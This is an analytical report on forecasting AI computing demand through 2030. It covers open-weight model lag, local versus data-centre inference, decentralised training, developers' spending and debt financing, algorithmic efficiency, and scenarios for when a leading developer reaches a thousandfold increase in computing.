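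Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research up to late 2026, contains no newer estimate for home graphics cards. But in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Osman, an advocate of local AI, predicted that one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. If he is right, home cards will trail even an open-weight model by about a year and a half, a longer lag than Epoch AI measured against the whole frontier in 2025.

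Newer estimates exist for open-weight models of any size:

| Date | What researchers compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
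| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | About 3 months |

The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

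*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months where the questions are public and 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the longer lag may be closer to what a customer would notice.

None of these newer lags applies to a home computer. The model that was three months behind in December 2026 needs fifty gaming cards to run.

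### Where open-weight models run

Open-weight models have become popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Matsuoka reports that Chinese open-weight models produced under 2% of the service's tokens in late 2024, more than half by early 2026 and roughly 60% by July. But OpenRouter sends requests to companies that host models on their own or rented chips. Its figures exclude models that people run at home, so they can't show whether individuals are buying hardware.

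Releasing the weights can let a developer use other companies' data centres. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. It planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let other organisations serve the model on their own chips, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Open developers add to demand for computing in this way, but cloud companies place the orders.

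Competition among hosts also weakens the financial case for a home machine. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect the price of using an open-weight model to stay close to the cost of the chips, because anyone may host one. Across open and closed models together, they found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and late 2025.

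Suppose a person pays $1,000 a year for a hosted model and could do the same work on a $2,500 machine. If the hosted price falls fivefold every year, the machine saves $1,000 in the first year, $200 in the second and $40 in the third. It will never save more than $1,250 in total. This calculation slightly understates the machine's value, because its owner can keep switching to better small models, and the memory shortage may have slowed the fall in hosted prices since 2025. People also run models at home for reasons other than money, such as privacy.

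### Sales of home and office machines

Matsuoka mentions companies running open-weight models on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, and on clusters of Apple's Mac minis, but gives no sales figures. Nvidia's accounts do put an upper limit on its sales in this market. Its Edge Computing revenue, which covers everything outside data centres, rose by $2.4 billion between the October quarters of 2025 and 2026. Even if people running AI on their own machines caused all of that increase, it was less than a twentieth of the $56.4 billion rise in data-centre revenue.

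This leaves out Apple and everyone who runs a model on a gaming card they already had. Those people use more computing without buying new hardware, so local AI could become quite common before it has much effect on chip sales.

### Michael Black's "good enough" argument

Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, expects demand to move from data centres to users' devices. People of ordinary intelligence do most jobs today, so a model needs only human-level ability to replace their work. He thinks open models will soon reach that level, if they haven't already. Such a model needs to be trained only once, and adapting it to a particular business is cheap, so demand for training will fall while demand for inference rises. To save money, providers will then move inference onto customers' phones and laptops, which will need new chips.

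Black compares this with the history of Intel. In the 1990s new software made computers feel slow, so people eagerly bought each new processor. Later they mostly used computers for email, video and the web, which needed only limited computing power, so the pressure to upgrade faded.

The comparison supports only part of the forecast. If AI follows the same path, people will buy new devices until their devices are good enough and then replace them less often, as Thompson and Spanuth described. Individuals would drive demand for a few years at most. In 2026 the shift had hardly begun, since phone makers were responding to high memory prices by putting less memory in some models.

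A fixed standard of "good enough" may not last, either. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models stay in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Customers' spending is consistent with this so far. In late May 2026, by Matsuoka's figures, Anthropic earned about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter from 11% of the tokens, so customers paid nearly six times as much per token for its models as for everyone else's.

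Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) draws almost the opposite conclusion from Black's about spending on training. It points out that if home users can have any given ability within a year, a frontier developer can't rely on that ability for revenue for long. The developer has to keep building better models or offer better services around them. Good models that run at home could therefore push institutions to buy more computing for research, as long as investors or customers will still pay for it.

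### Shared chips and agents

A data centre has two large advantages over a home machine. It can process several users' requests together, reading the model's parameters from memory once to produce a token for each user. It can also keep its chips busy. Excluding electricity, a $2,500 card that lasts four years costs $1.71 per hour of use if its owner runs it for an hour a day, and about 7 cents if it runs all the time. Matsuoka cites a study in which a million output tokens from identical H100s cost from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how heavily customers used the chips.

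People buying a home computer in 2026 also pay current memory prices, while many data centres are full of chips bought before the shortage. Matsuoka estimates that reading the same amount of data from memory costs a new data centre 3.2 times as much as it costs the owner of older chips that have already paid for themselves. Someone buying a new computer for home use is in much the same position as the new data centre.

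Agents make local computing harder but also more attractive. On OpenRouter, agents overtook people as the main source of traffic around February 2026 and used roughly fifteen times as many tokens per request. They read long documents and their own earlier work, so they need a large KV cache, which is hard to fit in a gaming card's limited memory. But an agent can work all night, which makes a home card that would otherwise sit idle for 23 hours a day much better value, at least for jobs that a small model can do and nobody needs in a hurry.

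### Matsuoka's scenarios for 2026 to 2030

Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, tried to work out what would happen to data centres if open models and local machines took much of their business. The main assumptions were:

- data-centre capacity grows by 45% in 2027, 40% in 2028, 30% in 2029 and 15% in 2030
- the data that chips must read from memory for each token falls by 30% a year, as software improves
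- the cost of a frontier training run rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030
- a "good enough" model, built by further training of an open one, costs $40 million in 2026 and 40% less each year after that
- memory prices either return to normal from 2028 or stay high until 2030

On the first two assumptions, capacity grows 2.6-fold by 2029, while demand for it each year is multiplied by the growth in tokens times 0.7. If data centres start out full, the results are:

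| Yearly growth in tokens | Yearly growth in data read | Total growth by 2029 | Share of capacity needed in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times | 44% |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 104% |
| 2.5 times | 1.75 times | 5.4 times | 203% |

Token use has to double every year to keep the new data centres busy. Only tokens bought from data centres count towards that growth, so a shift to local machines has the same effect on data centre owners as a fall in demand. If token use doubled every year but 30% of tokens came from customers' own machines by 2029, data centres would use only about 73% of their capacity.

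Matsuoka gives five scenarios:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Owners of older, paid-off chips set the prices, and other companies rent from them | 25% |
| Cheap open models and local computing take so much demand that new data centres lose money | 25% |
| Use grows fast enough to fill all the new data centres | 20% |
| Open models do routine work, while customers still pay high prices for closed models on hard tasks | 18% |
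| Export controls on models split the world into separate markets | 12% |

These probabilities are personal judgements. Over five drafts, the estimated chance of a crash rose from 15% to 30%, then fell to 25%. Matsuoka raised it largely because companies seemed to start economising on tokens in the spring of 2026, but had only weeks of evidence and wanted two more quarters' worth before drawing a conclusion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue has since grown by another 21% in a single quarter. This growth doesn't rule out a crash, because customers order chips well before they need them, but none had begun by October.

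Even the crash would not necessarily shift demand from institutions to individuals. The local machines in Matsuoka's account belong mostly to companies that want to keep their data private, including many in Japan and Europe that distrust American providers. If these companies' orders replaced those of the hyperscalers, a forecaster would have to follow thousands of company budgets instead of five, but not the budgets of hundreds of millions of households.

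### Training over the internet

Individuals could also pool their machines to train models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company links several of its own data centres. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute chips over the internet. Only the decentralised arrangement could make individuals important to training.

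The main technical obstacle is the speed of home internet connections. In the simplest method, every machine has a copy of the model and sends its corrections to the others after each step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years to train this way at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

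Researchers have found ways around much of this. With a method called DiLoCo, machines can work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, which would cut the 5,000 years to ten. Sending each correction in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that further, to about 15 months. But learning becomes less efficient. Going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single data centre for the same result. A gaming card also can't hold a copy of a large model, so volunteers need other methods that split the model between machines.

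Epoch AI concludes that very large decentralised training runs are technically feasible, but that volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips for them this decade. The largest decentralised runs up to 2025 used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest centralised ones. The computation they used had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates lasted.

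Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, gives a rough idea of how much computing volunteers could contribute to AI training. At its peak it had about 280,000 GPUs, which in 100 days could in principle have done 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work, so the real total would be lower. They also expect hyperscalers to copy any technique that proves useful.

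Folding@home's volunteers mostly lent computers they already owned, so a similar network for AI would add little to chip sales. Bitcoin, by contrast, leads people to buy hardware because it pays them for mining. Its miners have about $30 billion of equipment and buildings, an amount that Epoch AI estimates would pay for a data centre large enough for a frontier training run in 2025. A training network that paid its contributors equally well would need income from the finished model, which is hard to collect once anyone can download the weights for free.

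## What forecasts of AI computing depend on now

OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a developer must spend about 3.1 times as much every year (4 ÷ 1.3) to keep up this pace. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at roughly three times its 2025 spending, which closely fits this rate.

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithms give each factor's share of the growth:

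| Yearly improvement in chips per dollar | Growth in spending needed for fourfold computing | Share of growth due to spending |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1 times | 81% |
| 49% | 2.7 times | 71% |

Over a longer period, Epoch AI similarly finds that the computation used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

Forecasts of AI computing are therefore far more sensitive to errors about spending than to errors about chips. A five-year forecast that assumes chips improve by 30% a year and spending grows 3.1-fold a year would be 1.5 times too high if chips improved by only 20% a year, but about 280 times too high if spending stayed flat.

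It is hard to see who could keep increasing spending at the recent rate. You found that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's growth continued from nearly $40 billion a year in late 2026, it would spend about $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in 2028 and $2.6 trillion in 2029.

Anthropic's own commitments are much smaller. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites the company's November filing, in which Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. Spread evenly from October 2026, that $448 billion is about $105 billion a year. A single year of fourfold growth would exceed that rate.

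OpenAI's plans also imply slower growth. It had 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025 and told investors in April 2026 that it wanted 30 by 2030. That would be growth of about 74% a year, whereas its capacity had tripled in each of the previous two years.

But developers keep raising their spending plans. 龙 writes in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that in December 2025 Anthropic expected to spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029. By September 2026 it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion over about ten years. Signed commitments are probably closer to a minimum for future spending than to a forecast of it.

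### When two developers use most of the world's chips

In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out that a developer can grow faster than the industry only until it uses most of the industry's output. In his example, which he called naive, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share then rises by a third each year. The table sets the world total at 100 to begin with:

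| Years from the start | World total | Two developers | Their share | Everyone else | Everyone else's growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 220 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 580 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 1,420 | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 2,980 | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 3,820 | 1.3 times |

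In the sixth year the two developers would need more chips than exist. The last column suggests that they would run into difficulty earlier. By the fifth year, Google's search and advertising, Meta's recommendation systems and every other company's AI would together be limited to growth of 28%. These buyers are rich and would presumably bid for more chips, so the two developers might stop gaining share well before they reached 80%.

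From then on, the leading developers' computing can grow only as fast as total production. For their computing to keep quadrupling every year, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to grow 3.1-fold each year. Josh You took $1 trillion as a plausible figure for 2027, almost 1% of world output. At that growth rate, spending would reach $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of what the world now produces. He concluded that this could happen only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

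He did not expect progress to stop abruptly. If a cloud company's purchases had been growing by 70% a year and then stopped growing, the most recent year's chips would make up more than half of its computing power. Spending the same amount the next year on slightly better chips would still add about 70% to the total.

More spending can't quickly raise the production of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited output in 2025, while processor dies did not. The main new memory factories won't open until 2028, so some of the extra spending before then will raise prices instead of producing more chips.

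Later data partly confirm the example. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, by a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, not threefold as he had assumed. The average since 2022 is higher, at about 3.3-fold. The date when the two developers reach 80% is very sensitive to this number:

| Yearly growth of the world total | Two developers reach 80%, if they quadruple yearly from the end of 2025 |
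|---|---|
| 2.6 times | Early 2029 |
| 3 times | Late 2030 |
| 3.3 times | Early 2033 |

The developers' own computing seems to be growing at least as fast as he assumed. With 30% better chips, OpenAI's threefold spending gives it 3.9 times as much computing, and Anthropic's fourfold spending would give it 5.2 times as much. But the figure for Anthropic is probably too high. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* reports that $5 billion of the company's $9.9 billion bill for the third quarter was for short-term capacity, which cost markedly more than the same computing under multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, the whole bill bought about a sixth less computing than it would have at long-term prices.

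### Debt, guarantees and contracts

Anthropic's computing bill rose from 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in the third. If computing spending keeps growing fourfold a year and revenue threefold, the bill will reach 77% of revenue in one year and pass 100% in two. Anthropic would then need investors or lenders to cover part of its computing bill and all of its other expenses.

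Rubio-Licht also reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter and attributes it mainly to computing. Most of the loss must have other causes, because revenue of $17 billion was well above the computing bill. Forecasters can learn more from the filing's warning that customers mostly pay by use and that many have no long-term contract. Those customers could leave at short notice, even though Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers for years.

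Hutcheson examined how lenders came to accept this risk. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since supplied or committed nearly $50 billion for the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

The largest piece is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, has also agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

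Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not guarantee. Lenders to the guaranteed part are also repaid first, so Hutcheson treats the gap of 2.75 percentage points as the most the guarantee could be worth. On $24 billion of debt, that is $660 million a year. Google provides similar support for about $15.2 billion of data-centre loans.

The deals support Hutcheson's view that finance won't soon limit frontier computing, at least for the next year or two, because these lenders actually committed money. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028, which would cost up to about $690 billion at the first deal's price. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) indicates that Broadcom had guaranteed a larger deal by November.

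However, the guarantees would most likely come due when Broadcom could least afford to pay them. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell, and in that case used chips would sell for little and Broadcom's own sales would be falling. The Bank of England was referring to this kind of link in November 2026 when it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank warned that stress in one part of the market was more likely to spread to others.

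The Information takes a gloomier view than Hutcheson and names capital as the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and the consultancy McKinsey's projection of 156 gigawatts by 2030 would require nearly $7 trillion. The Information's judgement draws on a discussion that included executives of three neoclouds, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies may well struggle to borrow on the terms Anthropic can get with backing from Google and Broadcom, so each view could be right about different buyers.

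A single company can also change its plans. Anthropic's deal to rent SpaceXAI's data centres runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so a forecast that counts on all three years of computing could soon be wrong. The contract costs $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate, or 38% of Anthropic's third-quarter bill. A change of plan at Amazon or Google would matter even more, because the two companies, which also invest in Anthropic, account for 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts in Anthropic's recent deals.

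Governments can remove a buyer from the market. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such a rule could make a forecast for one Chinese laboratory completely wrong but might hardly change a forecast of the world total. As long as chip production limits the supply of computing, other buyers would probably take whatever chips Chinese companies could not rent.

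### Few buyers or many

With many buyers, forecasts are less exposed to decisions like these. Suppose each of n equal buyers spends an amount that typically differs from its plan by 50%. If they decide independently, the typical error in the total is 50% ÷ √n. If their decisions have a correlation of ρ, it is

50% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Number of buyers | Independent decisions (ρ = 0) | Decisions that tend to move together (ρ = 0.5) |
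|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 43% |
| 5 | 22% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 35% |

Many buyers make a forecast much steadier only if they have different reasons to buy. Ten thousand start-ups that all depend on the same investor mood would be hardly more predictable than five hyperscalers. Households are probably closer to the middle column in normal times, though a recession would push them towards the right-hand column.

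Household budgets also set a low limit on what consumers can spend on AI. If all of OpenAI's billion users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $240 billion a year, about a quarter of what the industry is spending on AI chips and data centres. OpenAI's actual revenue for all of 2025 was only about $13 per user. A flat price doesn't suit heavy use either, as an expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Someone who uses a chatbot ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so providers limit how much subscribers can use.

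Businesses can pay more, and their spending has so far grown very fast. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*. They calculate that if this revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They use this calculation to show that either growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy, and don't consider it a reasonable forecast.

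How soon growth slows depends partly on why customers are spending more. If they are still discovering what existing models can do, revenue will level off once most customers have found out. If each better model can do new kinds of work, as happened with coding agents in late 2025, revenue can keep growing for as long as the models improve. You and Bye note that growth in 2026 fits either explanation, because a burst of spending on coding agents could fade the way OpenAI's growth slowed after the launch of ChatGPT.

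AI developers still face risk when they sell to many customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how they often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. If they buy too much, they lose money on idle chips, and if they buy too little, customers hit usage limits and go to a rival.

### What better algorithms change

All these figures measure computing, but not how much of it an AI model needs. Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that models need less than outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*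 (2026).

That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, from early 2023. Growth of 4.4 times a year would have multiplied that estimate by 85 in three years. At 2025 prices, about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $110 million, or about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. But another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows exceptions and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The figure means that the size of a typical training run has become a poor guide to how much computing a developer buys, but it does not show that the biggest runs have stopped growing.

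*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a developer's computing also quadruples, its effective computing grows 24-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, as before, algorithms would account for 56% of this growth, spending for 35% and chips for 8%, which is consistent with Kaplan's account.

Estimates of how fast AI software improves are indirect. Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks with estimates of their training computation, works out how much of the improvement the extra computation explains, and attributes the rest to software. McCandlish thinks that outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's training computation. If those overestimates also grew over time, outsiders have attributed some gains from software to computation, and algorithms have improved faster than they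 estimated.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips improve by 30% a year, effective computing would grow 7.8-fold a year even with flat spending. It would reach a thousand times its starting level in about three and a half years. Whether this could happen depends on how much computing algorithmic progress itself requires.

There are two reasons to think it needs a lot. Researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

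(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast if research computing stays the same, and four times as fast if it also quadruples. A developer with better AI therefore has a strong reason to buy more chips for research. Halving research computing slows progress by 27%. These figures come from a formula with assumed exponents, but some effect of this kind seems very likely.

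Many new algorithms also help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% on a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. If developers stopped enlarging their runs, they would miss some of these gains. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure progress, and asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

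Andrew Trask argues in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that demand for chips could collapse much faster than anyone can cancel a data centre. He reasons that if a new version of an algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computing, 90% of what people paid for the old version was waste. A new chip takes months to install, but a company can adopt better software the day after someone publishes it.

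Trask compares an early language model to a librarian who reads every book in the library before producing each word of an answer. The estimate of the total waste has three parts:

| Source of waste | Trask's estimate of the possible saving |
|---|---|
| Using far more of the model than a question needs | 4,000 to 39 million times |
| Models larger than their knowledge requires | 10 to 40 times |
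| Retraining from scratch | Nearly all training, which Trask puts at five-sevenths of computing |

Multiplying these together gives a saving of 140,000 to 5.5 billion times. A range that wide is closer to a guess than an estimate, and Trask admits that the numbers are crude. Most of the range comes from counting how many books and pages a library holds. The largest saving would also do little to ease the memory shortage, because a model like GLM-5.2 must keep even its unused parameters in memory.

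The stronger reply is that people use more of something when it gets cheaper. If the computing needed for a task falls by a factor of k, and the amount of use rises by e% for every 1% fall in price, total demand for computing changes by a factor of k^(e − 1). For a tenfold gain in efficiency:

| e | Change in use | Change in demand for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Falls to about a third |
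| 1 | 10 times | No change |
| 1.3 | 20 times | Doubles |

Experience since 2024 suggests that the price elasticity of demand for AI is above 1. The price of a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, yet customers' total spending has more than tripled each year and demand for chips has grown. Chip rents also rose in 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says this is what one would expect if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips, because a better algorithm lets each chip do more valuable work and companies will pay more for the chip. However, these figures can't isolate the effect of price, because models also became able to do new things.

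Trask cites GPT-5, which took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, as a sign that OpenAI had begun to care about efficiency more than scale. But OpenAI then tripled its computing budget, so it evidently found other uses for the chips it saved on training.

Trask's point about timing still holds despite this reply. Customers need months to find new uses and rewrite their software, so if a tenfold efficiency gain arrived overnight and use only doubled in the first quarter, demand for computing would fall by 80% for a while. Developers might use the spare computing for research, as they have so far. But a company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres could go bankrupt before demand recovered, even if Trask were wrong about the long run.

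### How recent forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

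| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
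| Share of work tasks done with AI (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

*AI 2027* predicted faster AI progress than actually occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%, and Todd's range is 70% to 90%. Yet *AI 2027* underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, and the largest company's revenue was 1.7 times its forecast. The forecasts of the 1990s also underestimated budgets.

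Todd's median revenue forecast for frontier developers, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may instead be too high. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing after August as they had since January, they would end the year at about $196 billion. Todd explains that the earlier, slower forecasts were made in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so Todd often chose a number halfway between.

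This record is a reason to raise forecasts that assume an early slowdown. But it covers only 18 months of rapid growth, when anyone who predicted more growth would have been right. A method that did well then could fail badly at the first downturn. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expect the growth of training computation to slow.

### Three scenarios for transformative computing

Nobody knows how much computing transformative AI needs, so the table uses a benchmark, the date when a leading developer would have a thousand times the computing it had at the end of 2025. The dates assume that this computing quadruples each year at first and that chips improve by 30% a year throughout. They do not account for improvements in algorithms.

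| Scenario | What happens after the fourfold growth | Date of a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated spending continues | From early 2029 computing grows 2.2-fold a year, in line with total production | 2032 |
| Spending stalls | From the end of 2027 the developer's budget stays flat | 2043 |
| Demand spreads to many users | From the end of 2027 total spending grows by 50% a year and the developer's share of computing halves | 2035 |

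Concentrated spending can continue only if lenders keep accepting supplier guarantees and the industry raises its capital spending by 70% a year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Customers would have to be getting enormous value from AI by then, so the scenario nearly assumes the economic transformation whose date it is meant to predict. Forecasters can check whether spending is still concentrated by tracking the share of the world's working AI computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. That share will rise from 20% to about 31% by the end of 2026 if the two companies quadruple their computing that year while the total grows 2.6-fold.

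A stall could happen even if the technology works. Revenue could grow more slowly than the bills, or one large default could frighten lenders. The date is the least certain of the three, because it moves from 2043 to 2038 if chips improve by 49% a year, and because idle data centres would make computing cheap for anyone who still had money. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, transformative AI might arrive long before either date. The interest rate on debt that no supplier guarantees would probably be the earliest warning sign. Lenders to Anthropic's chip project accepted 8.5% in 2026. If rates on similar deals rose sharply, or lenders refused to make them, it would mean that lenders had begun to doubt the revenue.

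Demand could spread if open-weight models became good enough for most work and thousands of companies bought or rented their own computing. The world's total computing would keep growing, but less of it would be available to any one project. This scenario assumes that businesses increase their AI budgets by 50% a year out of their own income, which is slow by 2026 standards but very fast for an ordinary business expense. Evidence for it would be OpenAI and Anthropic losing share while total chip sales rose, with the growth coming from customers that don't rent their chips to the same few developers.
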